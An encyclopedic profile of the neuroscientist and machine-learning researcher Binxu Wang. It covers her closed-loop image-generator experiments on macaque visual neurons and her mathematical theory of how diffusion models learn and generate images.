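# Binxu Wang's career and research on visual neurons, diffusion models and interpretability

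## Career from physics in Beijing to the Kempner Institute

Binxu Wang is a neuroscientist and machine-learning researcher who studies how brains represent images and how artificial networks generate them. She trained in physics at Peking University, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Washington University in St. Louis in 2023, and then spent three years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute. For her doctorate, she used image-generating networks to find what neurons in the monkey visual system respond to. She later studied the generating networks themselves, using mathematics and examining the inner workings of trained networks.

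### Physics and theoretical neuroscience, 2013 to 2018

Wang grew up in Beijing and entered Peking University in September 2013. She majored in physics at Yuanpei College, the university's liberal arts college, and also studied a good deal of mathematics, philosophy and psychology, according to *Binxu Wang*, her staff profile at the Kempner Institute. In her third year she turned from physics to the study of minds and brains, where she continued to use mathematics. She explains in *At the Frontier of Intelligence*, a first-person piece for Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, that classical physics had already accounted for most of what people meet in daily life, and that minds and brains were the greater mystery.

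From 2016 to 2018 she worked with Louis Tao, a computational neuroscientist at Peking University. One project concerned the synfire chain, a model in which each group of neurons triggers the next to fire. Wang reports in her CV that the chain passed on the most information at a bifurcation point, a setting at which the system's behaviour changes in kind. The other project was a model of how one circuit could copy the connection strengths of another. It relied on rhythmic activity and on the Hebbian rule, under which a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins fire together. Each project led to a journal paper on which Wang shared first authorship.

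A smaller project from 2017 is closer to her later work. Shiming Tang, also at Peking University, had simultaneous recordings from many neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex, and Wang compared the shape of a set of images with the shape of the neurons' responses to it. For instance, a bar looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so pictures of it at every angle form a closed loop, and one can check whether the responses form a loop too. She could recover some quite unusual shapes from the responses alone.

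### The doctorate, 2018 to 2023

Wang moved to the United States in 2018 to start a PhD in neuroscience at Washington University. In 2019 she worked briefly in two laboratories there. In Timothy Holy's, she imaged the forebrains of larval zebrafish, and in Joshua Morgan's, she trained a Google neural network to trace neurons through electron-microscope images. She did her thesis work with Carlos Ponce, whose laboratory studies the ventral stream in monkeys.

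The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. The areas that matter for Wang's experiments are, in order, V1 (the primary visual cortex), V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). A V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the scene, and mostly to something simple such as an edge at a certain angle. When someone looks at a mug, it may fire at a short stretch of the rim. V4 neurons cover larger patches and respond to curves, corners and textures. A PIT neuron may respond to something closer to the mug's whole shape, and keep responding when the mug moves a little. It is hard to say exactly what a V4 or PIT neuron responds to, because the number of possible pictures is practically endless and an experimenter has time to show only a tiny fraction of them.

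Ponce uses an image generator to make the pictures. An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Many video games let players build a character's face with sliders for the nose, the jaw and so on, and the slider positions, written in order, are a list of numbers that describes the face. A generator's latent space is the space of all the lists it can take as input. A real generator has hundreds or thousands of sliders, none of them labelled, but a small change in the numbers usually makes a small change in the picture, which makes the latent space useful in an experiment. When Wang began her doctorate, the best generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator trains against a second network that distinguishes its pictures from real ones. She recalls that they could produce little more than cats and faces of people who did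 not exist.

With a generator in place, the experiment runs as a loop, a method called closed-loop optimisation. The monkey looks at a batch of generated pictures while electrodes record how strongly a neuron fires in response to each one. An algorithm takes the lists of numbers that produced the pictures with the strongest responses, varies them and feeds the new lists to the generator, which makes the next batch. In her account for Harvard GSAS, Wang compares this to a social-media feed, where a user's likes determine which posts come up next. The comparison is fair as long as the "like" is understood to be the neuron's firing rate and not the monkey's own preference.

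Wang recorded from awake monkeys for four years and developed a new algorithm for choosing the next batch of images. She thinks her physics training led her to view the results geometrically. She pictures a neuron's activity as a "tuning landscape" over a vast space of images, where the height at each point is the neuron's firing rate. Closed-loop optimisation climbs towards a peak in this landscape. The landscape view raises further questions, such as how steep the peak is and how far its slopes extend.

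In the autumn of 2021 Ponce moved his laboratory to Harvard Medical School, and Wang went with him. She spent the last two years of her doctorate there as a visiting student, with a Harvard predoctoral fellowship for 2022–23, but her degree is from Washington University. On 23 August 2023 she announced on the news page of her Harvard site that she had defended her thesis. Holy chaired the committee, which also included Gaia Tavoni, Gabriel Kreiman and Dennis Barbour. The dissertation is titled *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. Here the larger space contains every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the manifold is the surface formed by the images that a particular generator can make.

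### Diffusion models and the teaching series

Towards the end of the doctorate, Wang grew curious about the generator itself and how it makes a face or a scene from seemingly nothing. By then, diffusion models were displacing GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. A phone does something related when it cleans the grain out of a photograph taken in a dark room. If the grain hid the room completely and the phone removed a little at a time over dozens of rounds, it would end with a plausible room that nobody had photographed.

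A trained network called the denoiser estimates the clean image from a noisy one. To train it, engineers add a known amount of noise to a real image, run the denoiser on the result, and adjust the network to shrink the gap between its estimate and the original. They repeat this many millions of times. Subtracting the noisy image from the denoiser's estimate gives an arrow pointing from the noisy image to the estimate. Up to a factor that depends on the noise level, that arrow is the score, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable under the data. Much of Wang's theoretical work deals with why the end result is so often a new picture when the network has only trained on existing ones, which is far from obvious. In response to the common charge that AI merely recombines existing patterns, she asks whether the same could be said of human creativity.

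By the summer of 2022, Wang was teaching diffusion models in Machine Learning from Scratch, a workshop series of lectures and coding exercises that she organised at Harvard in 2022 and 2023. *Tutorial on Diffusion Generative Models came out in ML from Scratch* (Wang, 2022) announced the first of her diffusion sessions on 21 June. The session used a Gaussian mixture, a dataset made of a few bell-shaped clouds of points, for which the score can be written down exactly without a neural network. Her later theory also favours cases simple enough to solve on paper.

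The next session, on 1 November 2022, was about Stable Diffusion, a program released a few months earlier that turns a written prompt into an image. Wang gave it with John Vastola, who became her first collaborator on diffusion theory. In *Stable Diffusion*, Wang and Vastola (2022) showed a cat running through a desert in the style of Van Gogh, and said one reason to care about such a program was that it "could be a model of imagination". They then went through the program's denoiser, its representation of the words in the prompt, and the connection through which those words influence the image. About four months later, they posted their first joint paper on the mathematics of diffusion models.

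In April 2023 Wang added a tutorial on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and passes information between them. In the sentence "Maria put the soup back on the stove because it was cold," for example, "it" refers to the soup. To treat the word correctly, a transformer has to pass information from the token "soup" to the token "it". Components called attention heads determine which tokens pass information to which others. A large transformer has hundreds of heads or more, and different heads learn to make different kinds of connection.

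Newer image generators often combine diffusion models with transformers. In a diffusion transformer (DiT), the denoiser is a transformer whose tokens include small patches of the image. If the prompt asks for a cat to the left of a dog, the word "left" has to affect what appears in which patches. The attention heads are an obvious place to look for how that happens.

Wang also lectured on diffusion models at the Neuromatch Academy and Cold Spring Harbor Asia summer schools in 2023, and taught them as a guest in Demba Ba's deep-learning course at Harvard in April 2026. *Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Wang, 2026) divides the mathematics into sampling, which covers going from data to noise and back, and training, which covers how a network learns to do this.

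### The Kempner Institute, 2023 to 2026

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a Harvard research institute that brings together people who study brains and people who study AI. It works from what the Kempner Institute (2026) calls a bold premise: theories developed for AI can help explain how brains compute, and the next generation of AI will need principles that brains already use. In February 2023, Wang gave an invited lecture there on generative models in brains and machines. In October she joined as one of its first eight research fellows, alongside David Brandfonbrener, Wilka Carvalho, Jennifer Hu, Ilenna Jones, T. Anderson Keller, Eran Malach and Naomi Saphra. Harvard Gazette's *Announcing 2023 Kempner Institute research fellows* explains that fellows chose their own research topics, received a salary and research funds for up to three years,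 and were strongly encouraged to work across fields.

Wang used that freedom to continue her theoretical work with Vastola. They showed how much can be done by treating a dataset as a single bell-shaped cloud, and used the resulting formula to speed up image generation. With Cengiz Pehlevan, who leads a theory group at Harvard, she worked out how a simplified diffusion model learns and which features of the data it learns first. She was first and corresponding author on both lines of work. Another paper, with Pehlevan and Jacob Zavatone-Veth, was a spotlight at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

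Wang also led studies with the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky on how generative models learn rules. They compared how several kinds of model learned from puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people infer the missing figure in a grid. In a separate project with Sompolinsky's laboratory, she used ideas from diffusion models to build models of brain circuits.

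She continued to study visual neurons. The results from her years with Ponce appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. She also worked with Talia Konkle and Margaret Livingstone's laboratory on experiments in feature accentuation, which alters a picture to strengthen or weaken whatever a model predicts a neuron will respond to. If the neuron's firing doesn't change as predicted, the model is wrong about something. Wang's online list of papers, *Publications*, shows Jacob Prince as the first of eight authors on this work and Wang as the second. She and Thomas Fel, another of the eight, also worked together on concept dictionaries. These come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An entry may match a recognisable visual feature, such as an edge or an animal's ear.

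Concept dictionaries are one of the tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a network carry out a given behaviour, and how. Another is ablation, which means switching off one part to see what fails, much as someone might label a fuse box by switching off each fuse and noting which lights go out. Several parts of a network may contribute to the same behaviour, and one part may contribute to several, so researchers usually also want to know what a part does when it is on. Wang used methods of this kind with Jingxuan Fan and Xu Pan to trace how diffusion transformers place one object beside another, and was first author of the resulting paper.

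Her 2023 fellowship at Harvard lasted the full three years allowed. On 21 September, the Kempner Institute (2026) announced that she would finish that month. Older profiles that list her as a current Kempner fellow, such as the Pehlevan Group's *Binxu Wang*, are therefore out of date.

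## Experiments on neurons in the monkey visual system

Most of Wang's work on closed-loop optimisation is in five papers, all with Wang as first author and Ponce as the only co-author. Two describe improvements to the method, and the other three report studies that used it to examine how neurons in V1, V4 and PIT respond to pictures.

### A closed-loop experiment, step by step

Before the experiments begin, surgeons implant small arrays of electrodes in the monkey's visual areas. An electrode sometimes picks up a single neuron but more often a small cluster of neighbours, so it is safer to speak of recording sites. A session starts with a search for a site's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds. The experimenters flash an image at a grid of positions on the screen and note where the firing rises. They then choose one responsive site and centre all further pictures on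 its receptive field. Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, gives the timing and scoring of the loop that follows:

1. The monkey watches the screen while a batch of pictures appears, one at a time. Each picture stays up for 100 milliseconds, and a blank screen follows for 150.
2. A computer counts the site's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each picture appears. That count is the picture's score.
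3. The search algorithm uses the scores to propose new lists of numbers, from which the generator makes the next batch.

The loop runs for 20 to 80 rounds, until the firing levels off or has clearly failed to rise. Here *z* is a list of numbers, *G(z)* is the picture that the generator makes from it, and *f(G(z))* is the firing rate that the picture evokes. The algorithm looks for the *z* that makes *f(G(z))* as large as possible. According to Wang and Ponce's *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (2022), a session usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 pictures, over 20 to 40 minutes. The generator they used takes 4,096 numbers, so the algorithm cannot test each one separately even once.

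Researchers traditionally chose the pictures themselves: bars at various angles for V1, curved shapes for V4, and faces and other familiar categories for the inferotemporal cortex. This worked well for David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered that V1 neurons respond to edges. It is riskier further along the ventral stream, where a neuron that fires at a cat may be responding to the cat, to a pointed shape or to the texture of fur. Researchers who show it only cats and cars cannot tell which. In an interview with John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang says that calling such a cell a "cat neuron" is tempting and can be useful, but "can also be a trap". She and Ponce give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, a combination that no everyday label describes.

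In closed-loop optimisation, an algorithm chooses each picture. People still have some influence, because they chose the photographs used to train the generator, and every generator makes some kinds of picture better than others. Wang's most recent experiments use two generators partly for this reason.

### Two tools for searching the latent space

In 2021, GANs were the usual choice for this kind of experiment, but nobody had a general way to tell which of their unlabelled latent dimensions mattered. Wang and Ponce (2021) developed a way to measure this in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*. They make a small change δ*z* to a point in the latent space and measure how different the new picture looks using LPIPS, which approximates how similar two pictures look to people. For small changes, the squared difference is proportional to δ*z*ᵀ*H*δ*z*, where *H* is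 a square table with one row and one column for each latent dimension. The eigenvectors of *H* are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each one shows how fast the picture changes in that direction.

They applied this to seven GANs, and in each, a few directions accounted for most of the change in the image. The eigenvalues within a single generator differed by a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion. In BigGAN, which makes photorealistic objects, the strongest directions turned an animal's head or changed its size and distance, while weaker ones altered the background or the shading. More than half of the people in a viewing test saw no change along the weakest directions. The same directions tended to be strong throughout a given latent space, though less consistently in the StyleGAN generators than in the others.

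Wang and Ponce suggest that others had overlooked this imbalance because a direction picked at random mixes a little of every slider, strong and weak, so random directions all seem to change the picture at about the same rate. In DeePSim, the generator with 4,096 sliders, only about 500 dimensions turned out to matter, so searches in the monkey experiments could ignore the rest.

The other tool was a better search algorithm. Earlier closed-loop studies commonly used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best lists of numbers, mixes them and adds random changes. Searching is difficult with real neurons because the same picture doesn't evoke the same number of spikes each time. For their 2022 paper on algorithms, Wang and Ponce tested 12 alternatives on artificial neurons from image-recognition networks, adding noise to imitate real neurons. The best was covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which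 samples new lists around its current best guess and then moves that guess towards the lists that scored highest.

On artificial neurons, CMA's scores were on average 66% higher than the genetic algorithm's. The lead was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level. The researchers then ran both algorithms side by side in 14 experiments on two monkeys. In the 12 experiments where at least one algorithm raised the firing rate, CMA ended 44% higher than the genetic algorithm, close to its lead in the noisiest simulations.

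CMA is named for how it adjusts the shape of its cloud, but in 4,096 dimensions the standard settings adjusted the shape so slowly that it hardly changed. Wang and Ponce attributed much of CMA's success to the size of its steps. In DeePSim's latent space, multiplying every number in a vector by the same amount mostly changes the picture's contrast, while the content depends on the vector's direction. The vectors grow longer as the search goes on, so a step of the same length changes their direction less. The search therefore begins with large changes to the picture and finishes with fine ones.

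Wang and Ponce built this principle into a new algorithm, SphereCMA. It beat all the others on noise-free artificial neurons, but at the highest noise level it did slightly worse than the version of CMA they had used in the monkeys. Other researchers had designed that version, so the 44% gain came from an existing algorithm, and Wang's contribution was to show that it worked on neurons and explain why. Wang and Ponce received a best-paper nomination for the work at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation.

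### Mapping the landscape around a peak

An optimised picture marks a peak in a neuron's tuning landscape but doesn't show the landscape around it. Neuroscientists have long drawn tuning curves for simple stimuli, for example by rotating a bar and plotting the firing rate at each angle. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treated all such curves as slices through one much larger landscape. They used the loop to find a site's prototype, a picture that strongly activated it. They then chose a two-dimensional surface through the prototype in DeePSim's latent space, showed the monkey pictures from across that surface, and recorded the firing at each point, which produced something like a contour map of a hill.

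The hills were smooth and bell-shaped. Firing was highest at the prototype and fell gradually as the pictures became less like it, over a very wide range of pictures. Wang and Ponce conclude that a visual neuron's firing rate is better understood as a signal of how far the current picture is from the prototype. This would make the neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge less puzzling, since all three could be similarly far from a prototype that looks like none of them.

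The shape of the landscape changed systematically from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. By fitting models to these differences, Wang and Ponce inferred that neurons in higher areas have more "intrinsic feature dimensionality", meaning that more aspects of a picture have to be right at once. For example, a V1 neuron might need only an edge at the correct angle, while a PIT neuron might need a curve, a colour and a texture together. A search should therefore take longer for the PIT neuron. In their later recordings with the same generator, the search needed about 10 rounds in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in PIT to achieve 80% of its eventual gain. Wang's dissertation reports a similar trend in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, where artificial neurons in deeper layers were sensitive to more dimensions of the latent space. The figure for real neurons is still a model-based estimate, because a half-hour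 session is too short to test thousands of dimensions.

In a follow-up paper, *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied the maps' contour lines, which mathematicians call level sets. Here a level set contains all the pictures that evoke the same firing rate. The neuron is invariant to changes from one picture in the set to another, so its firing alone cannot distinguish them. Around a single peak, a contour is one closed loop. Where there are two peaks, the high contours form separate loops that merge lower down. Wang and Ponce turned this pattern of splitting and merging into a statistical signature for each map. The signature changed progressively along the ventral stream, and artificial neurons showed similar trends.

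### Textures, objects and the timing of responses

All these maps came from DeePSim, whose pictures are mostly colours, surfaces and swirls without a recognisable object. With that generator alone, Wang and Ponce might have missed sites that respond best to whole objects. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), they added BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs from 1,000 categories. Half of its 256 latent dimensions control the category, and the other half control variations such as pose and size. DeePSim is the more flexible generator. When they used both to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

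The two authors designed and ran the experiments together. In each session they chose one site and ran two loops on it, one with each generator, mixing the pictures so that the monkey saw both kinds in every round. They ran 170 sessions in two male macaques and kept 154, which covered 87 electrode locations. They counted a loop as a success if the site fired significantly more in two consecutive rounds than in the first two.

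| Area | Sessions | Successes with DeePSim (textures) | Successes with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

The gap in success rate between the generators is very wide in V1, though only ten sessions were run there, and it has closed by PIT. Between V4 and PIT, it closes mainly because DeePSim succeeds less often, as BigGAN's rise from 53% to 61% is small enough to be chance. Other measures are better evidence that objects suit PIT. In the PIT sessions where both loops succeeded, the final responses were practically equal, but the BigGAN loop reached them in about 18 rounds and the DeePSim loop in about 22. BigGAN's pictures also had an initial advantage in PIT that lasted through the early rounds, while in V1 and V4 DeePSim's textures soon caught up. In her dissertation, Wang describes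 the peaks in the landscapes of PIT neurons as lying closer to the surface formed by pictures of objects.

The two loops usually produced pictures that looked nothing alike. At one PIT site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The bird's neck had a curved edge much like the one in the DeePSim picture. An experimenter who saw only the BigGAN result might well have concluded that the site was selective for birds.

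To see whether this was typical, Wang and Ponce used AlexNet to mark the parts of each picture that best predicted the firing, and compared the marked areas across the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 when the pictures came from the same site and almost zero when they came from different sites. This difference is statistically reliable but small. It suggests that the two generators' pictures for a site tend to share local features, though some neurons may respond to unrelated things.

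In PIT, the optimised textures evoked more firing than the optimised objects from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the objects evoked more from about 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, the textures evoked more firing until about 110 milliseconds, and after that the two were level. The search algorithm received only each picture's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so nothing in the procedure favoured early firing for textures or late firing for objects. John describes the result as a shift from textures towards objects within a single response. That is fair as a comparison between two sets of pictures, but it doesn't show that a PIT neuron treats any one picture first as a texture and then as an object.

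### Could the generators explain the result?

Apart from their textures and objects, DeePSim and BigGAN have different architectures, different training and very different numbers of latent dimensions, any of which might make one easier to steer. Wang and Ponce mixed the two sets of pictures so that a drifting electrode or a tired monkey would affect both loops alike. They used the same search algorithm and settings for both generators, except for the step size, which they tuned on artificial neurons beforehand. Limiting the DeePSim search to its 500 or so strongest dimensions did not change the outcome, so the number of dimensions is an unlikely explanation.

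Wang and Ponce argue mainly by comparing the three brain areas. If BigGAN were simply harder to steer, it should have done worse than DeePSim in all of them, but in PIT it did about as well. This argument is convincing for PIT but less so for V1 and V4. When they ran the same paired loops on artificial neurons, DeePSim produced higher activity in every layer of the networks, including the final layer, which classifies the object. They attribute this to a known bias of such networks towards texture. But DeePSim could also be easier to steer whatever the target, in which case some of its advantage in V1 and V4 would have nothing to do with texture.

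The controls also cannot show why BigGAN suits PIT. The reason could be that its images contain whole objects, or that they share realistic shading or some other property with photographs. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of architecture, training objective and the features each generator represents, and they propose varying them one at a time.

They also used BigGAN to address an older disagreement about the shape of neurons' tuning curves. Some studies of face neurons had found ramp-shaped tuning, in which firing keeps rising as a feature becomes more extreme, whereas Wang and Ponce had found bell-shaped tuning, in which firing falls on either side of a peak. With two further monkeys, they started from the end point of a BigGAN search and moved away from it along about 20 directions chosen by the method from their 2021 paper. After successful searches, 52%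 of the curves that showed clear tuning were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After unsuccessful ones, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. A bell-shaped curve looks like a ramp when only one side of it is sampled, so both findings could be correct if the face studies sampled pictures further from the peak.

### Testing models of the visual system

The two generators did equally well in PIT, but none of the networks that Wang and Ponce tested matched this result. Most such networks also give one fixed response to a still image, so they can't reproduce the change between early and late firing. *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce's perspective for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, treats a network's built-in structure as a source of resemblance to the brain, in addition to what the network learns from its training pictures. An inductive bias is a tendency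 that a learning system has before it sees any data. For example, many image-recognition networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect it in every other corner without further training.

Researchers usually measure the resemblance with an encoding model. They show photographs to a trained network and an animal, and fit weights that convert the network's activity into a neuron's firing rate. A good model then predicts the neuron's response to new photographs. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a high score doesn't show that the model and the neuron work in the same way. For instance, cows usually stand on grass, so if a neuron responds to cows, a model that relies on either cows or grass will predict its firing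 quite well on ordinary photographs.

Feature accentuation can separate the two. The fitted weights define an encoding axis, a direction in the network's activity along which the predicted firing rises. The experimenters edit a photograph in small steps along that axis, show the series to the monkey, and check whether the firing rises and falls as predicted. The grass model would produce a series with an increasingly green field, and the neuron's firing would barely change. *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* describes an earlier use of the technique on models of human brain scans, to find which features of a scene each part of the ventral stream represents. Prince and Wang's group applied it to single sites in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex and found differences between models that their prediction scores had not shown.

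## Mathematical theory of how diffusion models learn and generate

In theoretical papers, Wang works out how much of a diffusion model's behaviour follows from the mean and covariance of its training images. They explain a surprising amount, especially early in generation, when the image is still mostly noise, but they can't account for sharp edges, fine textures or exact copies of training images.

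### The best denoiser for a single cloud of images

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a dataset is a cloud of such points. The mean, μ, is the centre of the cloud, which for a set of faces is a blurry average face. The covariance, Σ, is a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Two neighbouring pixels on a forehead tend to be bright or dark together, so their entry in the table is large.

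Suppose the cloud is Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped, so that μ and Σ describe it completely. For a noisy image *x*, the denoiser with the smallest average squared error gives the estimate

D(*x*) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(*x* − μ)

Here σ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 stands for the matrix version of division. The score is (D(*x*) − *x*)/σ².

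The principal components of the covariance are perpendicular directions. Each is a pattern across the whole picture, such as a light background behind a dark face, and its variance λ measures how much the images differ in that pattern. Under the formula, the denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the mean along each direction.

For example, at σ = 1 the denoiser keeps 80% of the deviation along a direction of variance 4, but only about 4% along a direction of variance 0.04. At σ = 0.1 it keeps 99.8% and 80%, respectively. People judge unreliable measurements similarly. If a thermometer is often wrong by ten degrees, a reading ten degrees above average is believable for outdoor air, which varies a lot in temperature, but not for a person's body.

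A diffusion model starts at a high noise level and gradually lowers it, so the high-variance directions take shape first. A direction with variance λ changes fastest when the noise level σ is near √λ, which is 2 for a variance of 4 and 0.2 for a variance of 0.04. In photographs, layout and lighting vary far more than the texture of hair, so the layout appears before the detail. Wang and Vastola compared this to a painter who begins with an outline in their first joint paper.

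For Gaussian data, the whole generation process also has a closed-form solution. If generation starts from noise at a high level σ_T, the finished image's deviation from the mean along each principal direction is the starting noise's deviation multiplied by √(λ/(λ + σ_T²)), where λ is the data's variance along that direction. The starting noise therefore determines the image, with each component weighted according to the data's covariance.

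### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Real photographs don't follow a single Gaussian distribution. If half of a dataset were cats and half were trucks, its mean would be a blur of the two, and that blur would be the most probable image under the Gaussian description. The formula should still work at high noise, because heavy noise obscures individual images while the dataset's overall position and spread remain detectable. When σ is much larger than the spread of the data, the exact score is almost the same as the score of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

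Wang and Vastola (2023), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application*, reported early evidence that trained networks behave this way. Their full study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024), compared the formula with three networks that other researchers had trained on small pictures of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQ). Generation in these networks starts at σ = 80 and ends close to zero. Above σ = 1.08, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the score in all three. This is less impressive at the highest noise levels, where nearly all of the score points back towards the middle of the data and a formula without covariance would also do well.

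Following the whole path from noise to image is a harder test, because small errors could add up. When both started from the same noise, the formula's path stayed close to the network's until the noise level σ had fallen to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 4.4 for the two sets of faces. The finished images still had similar colours, backgrounds, layout and shading, but the formula's versions lacked the right edges and textures.

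Wang and Vastola also compared the networks with the exact score of the training images. A network with that score could only reproduce its training images. At low noise, the exact score matched the networks worse than the Gaussian formula did. A mixture of several Gaussian clouds matched them better than either, but for CIFAR-10, using more than about 100 clouds made the match worse at low noise. Near the end of generation, even the best mixtures were far from a perfect match. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a rough layout becomes a sharp new picture in this last stage.

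Because of the match at high noise, a program can use the formula to compute the early part of the path in a single calculation and run the network only from an intermediate noise level. This saved roughly 15% to 30% of the network runs. The table shows one setting for each dataset. FID is a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, and lower is better.

| Training images | Network runs per image, normally | With the jump | FID, normally | With the jump |
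|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 25 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Animal faces | 79 | 59 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| Human faces | 79 | 67 | 2.46 | 2.56 |

Longer jumps reduce picture quality more. On human faces, cutting the number of runs to 55 raised the FID to 2.84. All these pictures were only 32 or 64 pixels across. Estimating the covariance for larger pictures takes many more training images. It may be impossible for a program that works from written prompts, because there may be no photographs that fit a given prompt.

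### What a network learns first

Wang and Vastola noticed that during training a network's score first approaches the Gaussian formula and only later departs from it. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) worked out the order in which a simplified denoiser learns the parts of the formula. Wang (2025) had posted an earlier, single-author version, *An Analytical Theory of Power Law Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*.

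The simplified denoiser is linear, D(*x*) = W*x* + b, where W is a table of adjustable weights and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each noise level has its own W and b. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the average squared error. For a linear denoiser, this error depends on the images only through μ and Σ, which is why Wang and Pehlevan could solve the equations for training exactly.

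The core of the argument is short. Take data with a mean of zero and a direction of variance λ, and let *w* be the fraction of the deviation that the denoiser currently keeps. Training changes *w* at the rate

d*w*/dτ = 2η[λ − (λ + σ²)*w*]

where τ is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The change stops when *w* reaches λ/(λ + σ²), the best value from the earlier formula. Until then, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate of 2η(λ + σ²).

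A direction takes shape in the generated image at noise levels where σ² is similar to λ or smaller. At these levels, the model learns the direction at a rate roughly proportional to λ, so the training time is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Wang and Pehlevan's full calculation over all noise levels gives the same law. A direction of variance 0.04 should therefore take about 100 times as long to learn as one of variance 4. This tendency to learn high-variance directions first is called spectral bias. Wang and Pehlevan suggest it could explain why image generators get finger joints and the strokes of letters wrong when training stops too early, though they did not test this directly.

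They then measured the order of learning in ordinary, nonlinear networks. The theory predicts that training time is proportional to 1/λ^α, with α about 1.

| Network and training data | Measured α | Extra time for a direction with a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, artificial Gaussian data | 1.05 to 1.13 | 11 to 13 times as long |
| Fully connected, human faces | 0.35 to 0.48 | 2 to 3 times as long |
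| Convolutional U-Net, human faces | about 0 | almost none |

Fully connected networks, in which every unit can use information from every pixel, produced the outlines of faces first and the details later, as the theory predicts. Wang and Pehlevan describe this bias as slightly weaker than predicted on real photographs. The order is clear, but "slightly" seems to understate the difference, since the theory predicts a factor of ten and they measured two or three.

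The U-Net, a common design for image generators, did not follow the law. Early in training, its pictures contained small coherent patches but no outline of a face. Variance grew at about the same time in all the directions where it had to grow. This is probably because a convolutional network works with small filters. Changing one filter alters broad and fine patterns together, so the network can't easily learn one before the other.

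Simulations of linear filters support this explanation. With filters 25 pixels wide, the high-variance directions still came first among those that had to grow. At 7 pixels the order vanished, and at 3 pixels, a common size in practice, it reversed. Narrow networks, which have fewer filters working in parallel, kept more of the predicted order, while wide ones learned nearly everything at once. Wang and Pehlevan leave a full theory of the U-Net to future work.

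Spectral bias may still occur in other practical models. A separate group, Wang, Han and Ding, in *FaPS*, presented at ICML 2026, found that diffusion models fitted coarse patterns earlier in training than fine ones. (This Wang is Xianglu Wang, not Binxu.)

### Why separately trained models make the same image

Two diffusion models trained on entirely different photographs from the same collection often produce nearly the same picture when they start from the same noise. Other groups had already reported this, and Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) set out to explain it in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer (DiT) on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. Starting from the same noise, all four models produced similar faces. The faces resembled one another more than they resembled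 the nearest training photographs, so the models were not simply copying.

Separately trained GANs don't usually behave like this. They can produce unrelated pictures from the same list of numbers, because nothing in their training settles what each number controls. In a diffusion model, the data determine the score, and the score determines which image a given noise pattern leads to.

In the Gaussian case, that image depends only on the starting noise, the mean and the covariance. Two large random samples of photographs from the same collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the formula gives nearly identical images for both. The networks' images look much like the formula's.

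The paper received an honourable mention in the ICML 2026 outstanding paper awards. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, credit it with proving that the consistency comes from the shared mean and covariance. But the proofs apply to linear denoisers. The evidence for real networks comes from experiments, and some of it is weak. Images closer to the formula's prediction tended to be more consistent between the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24.

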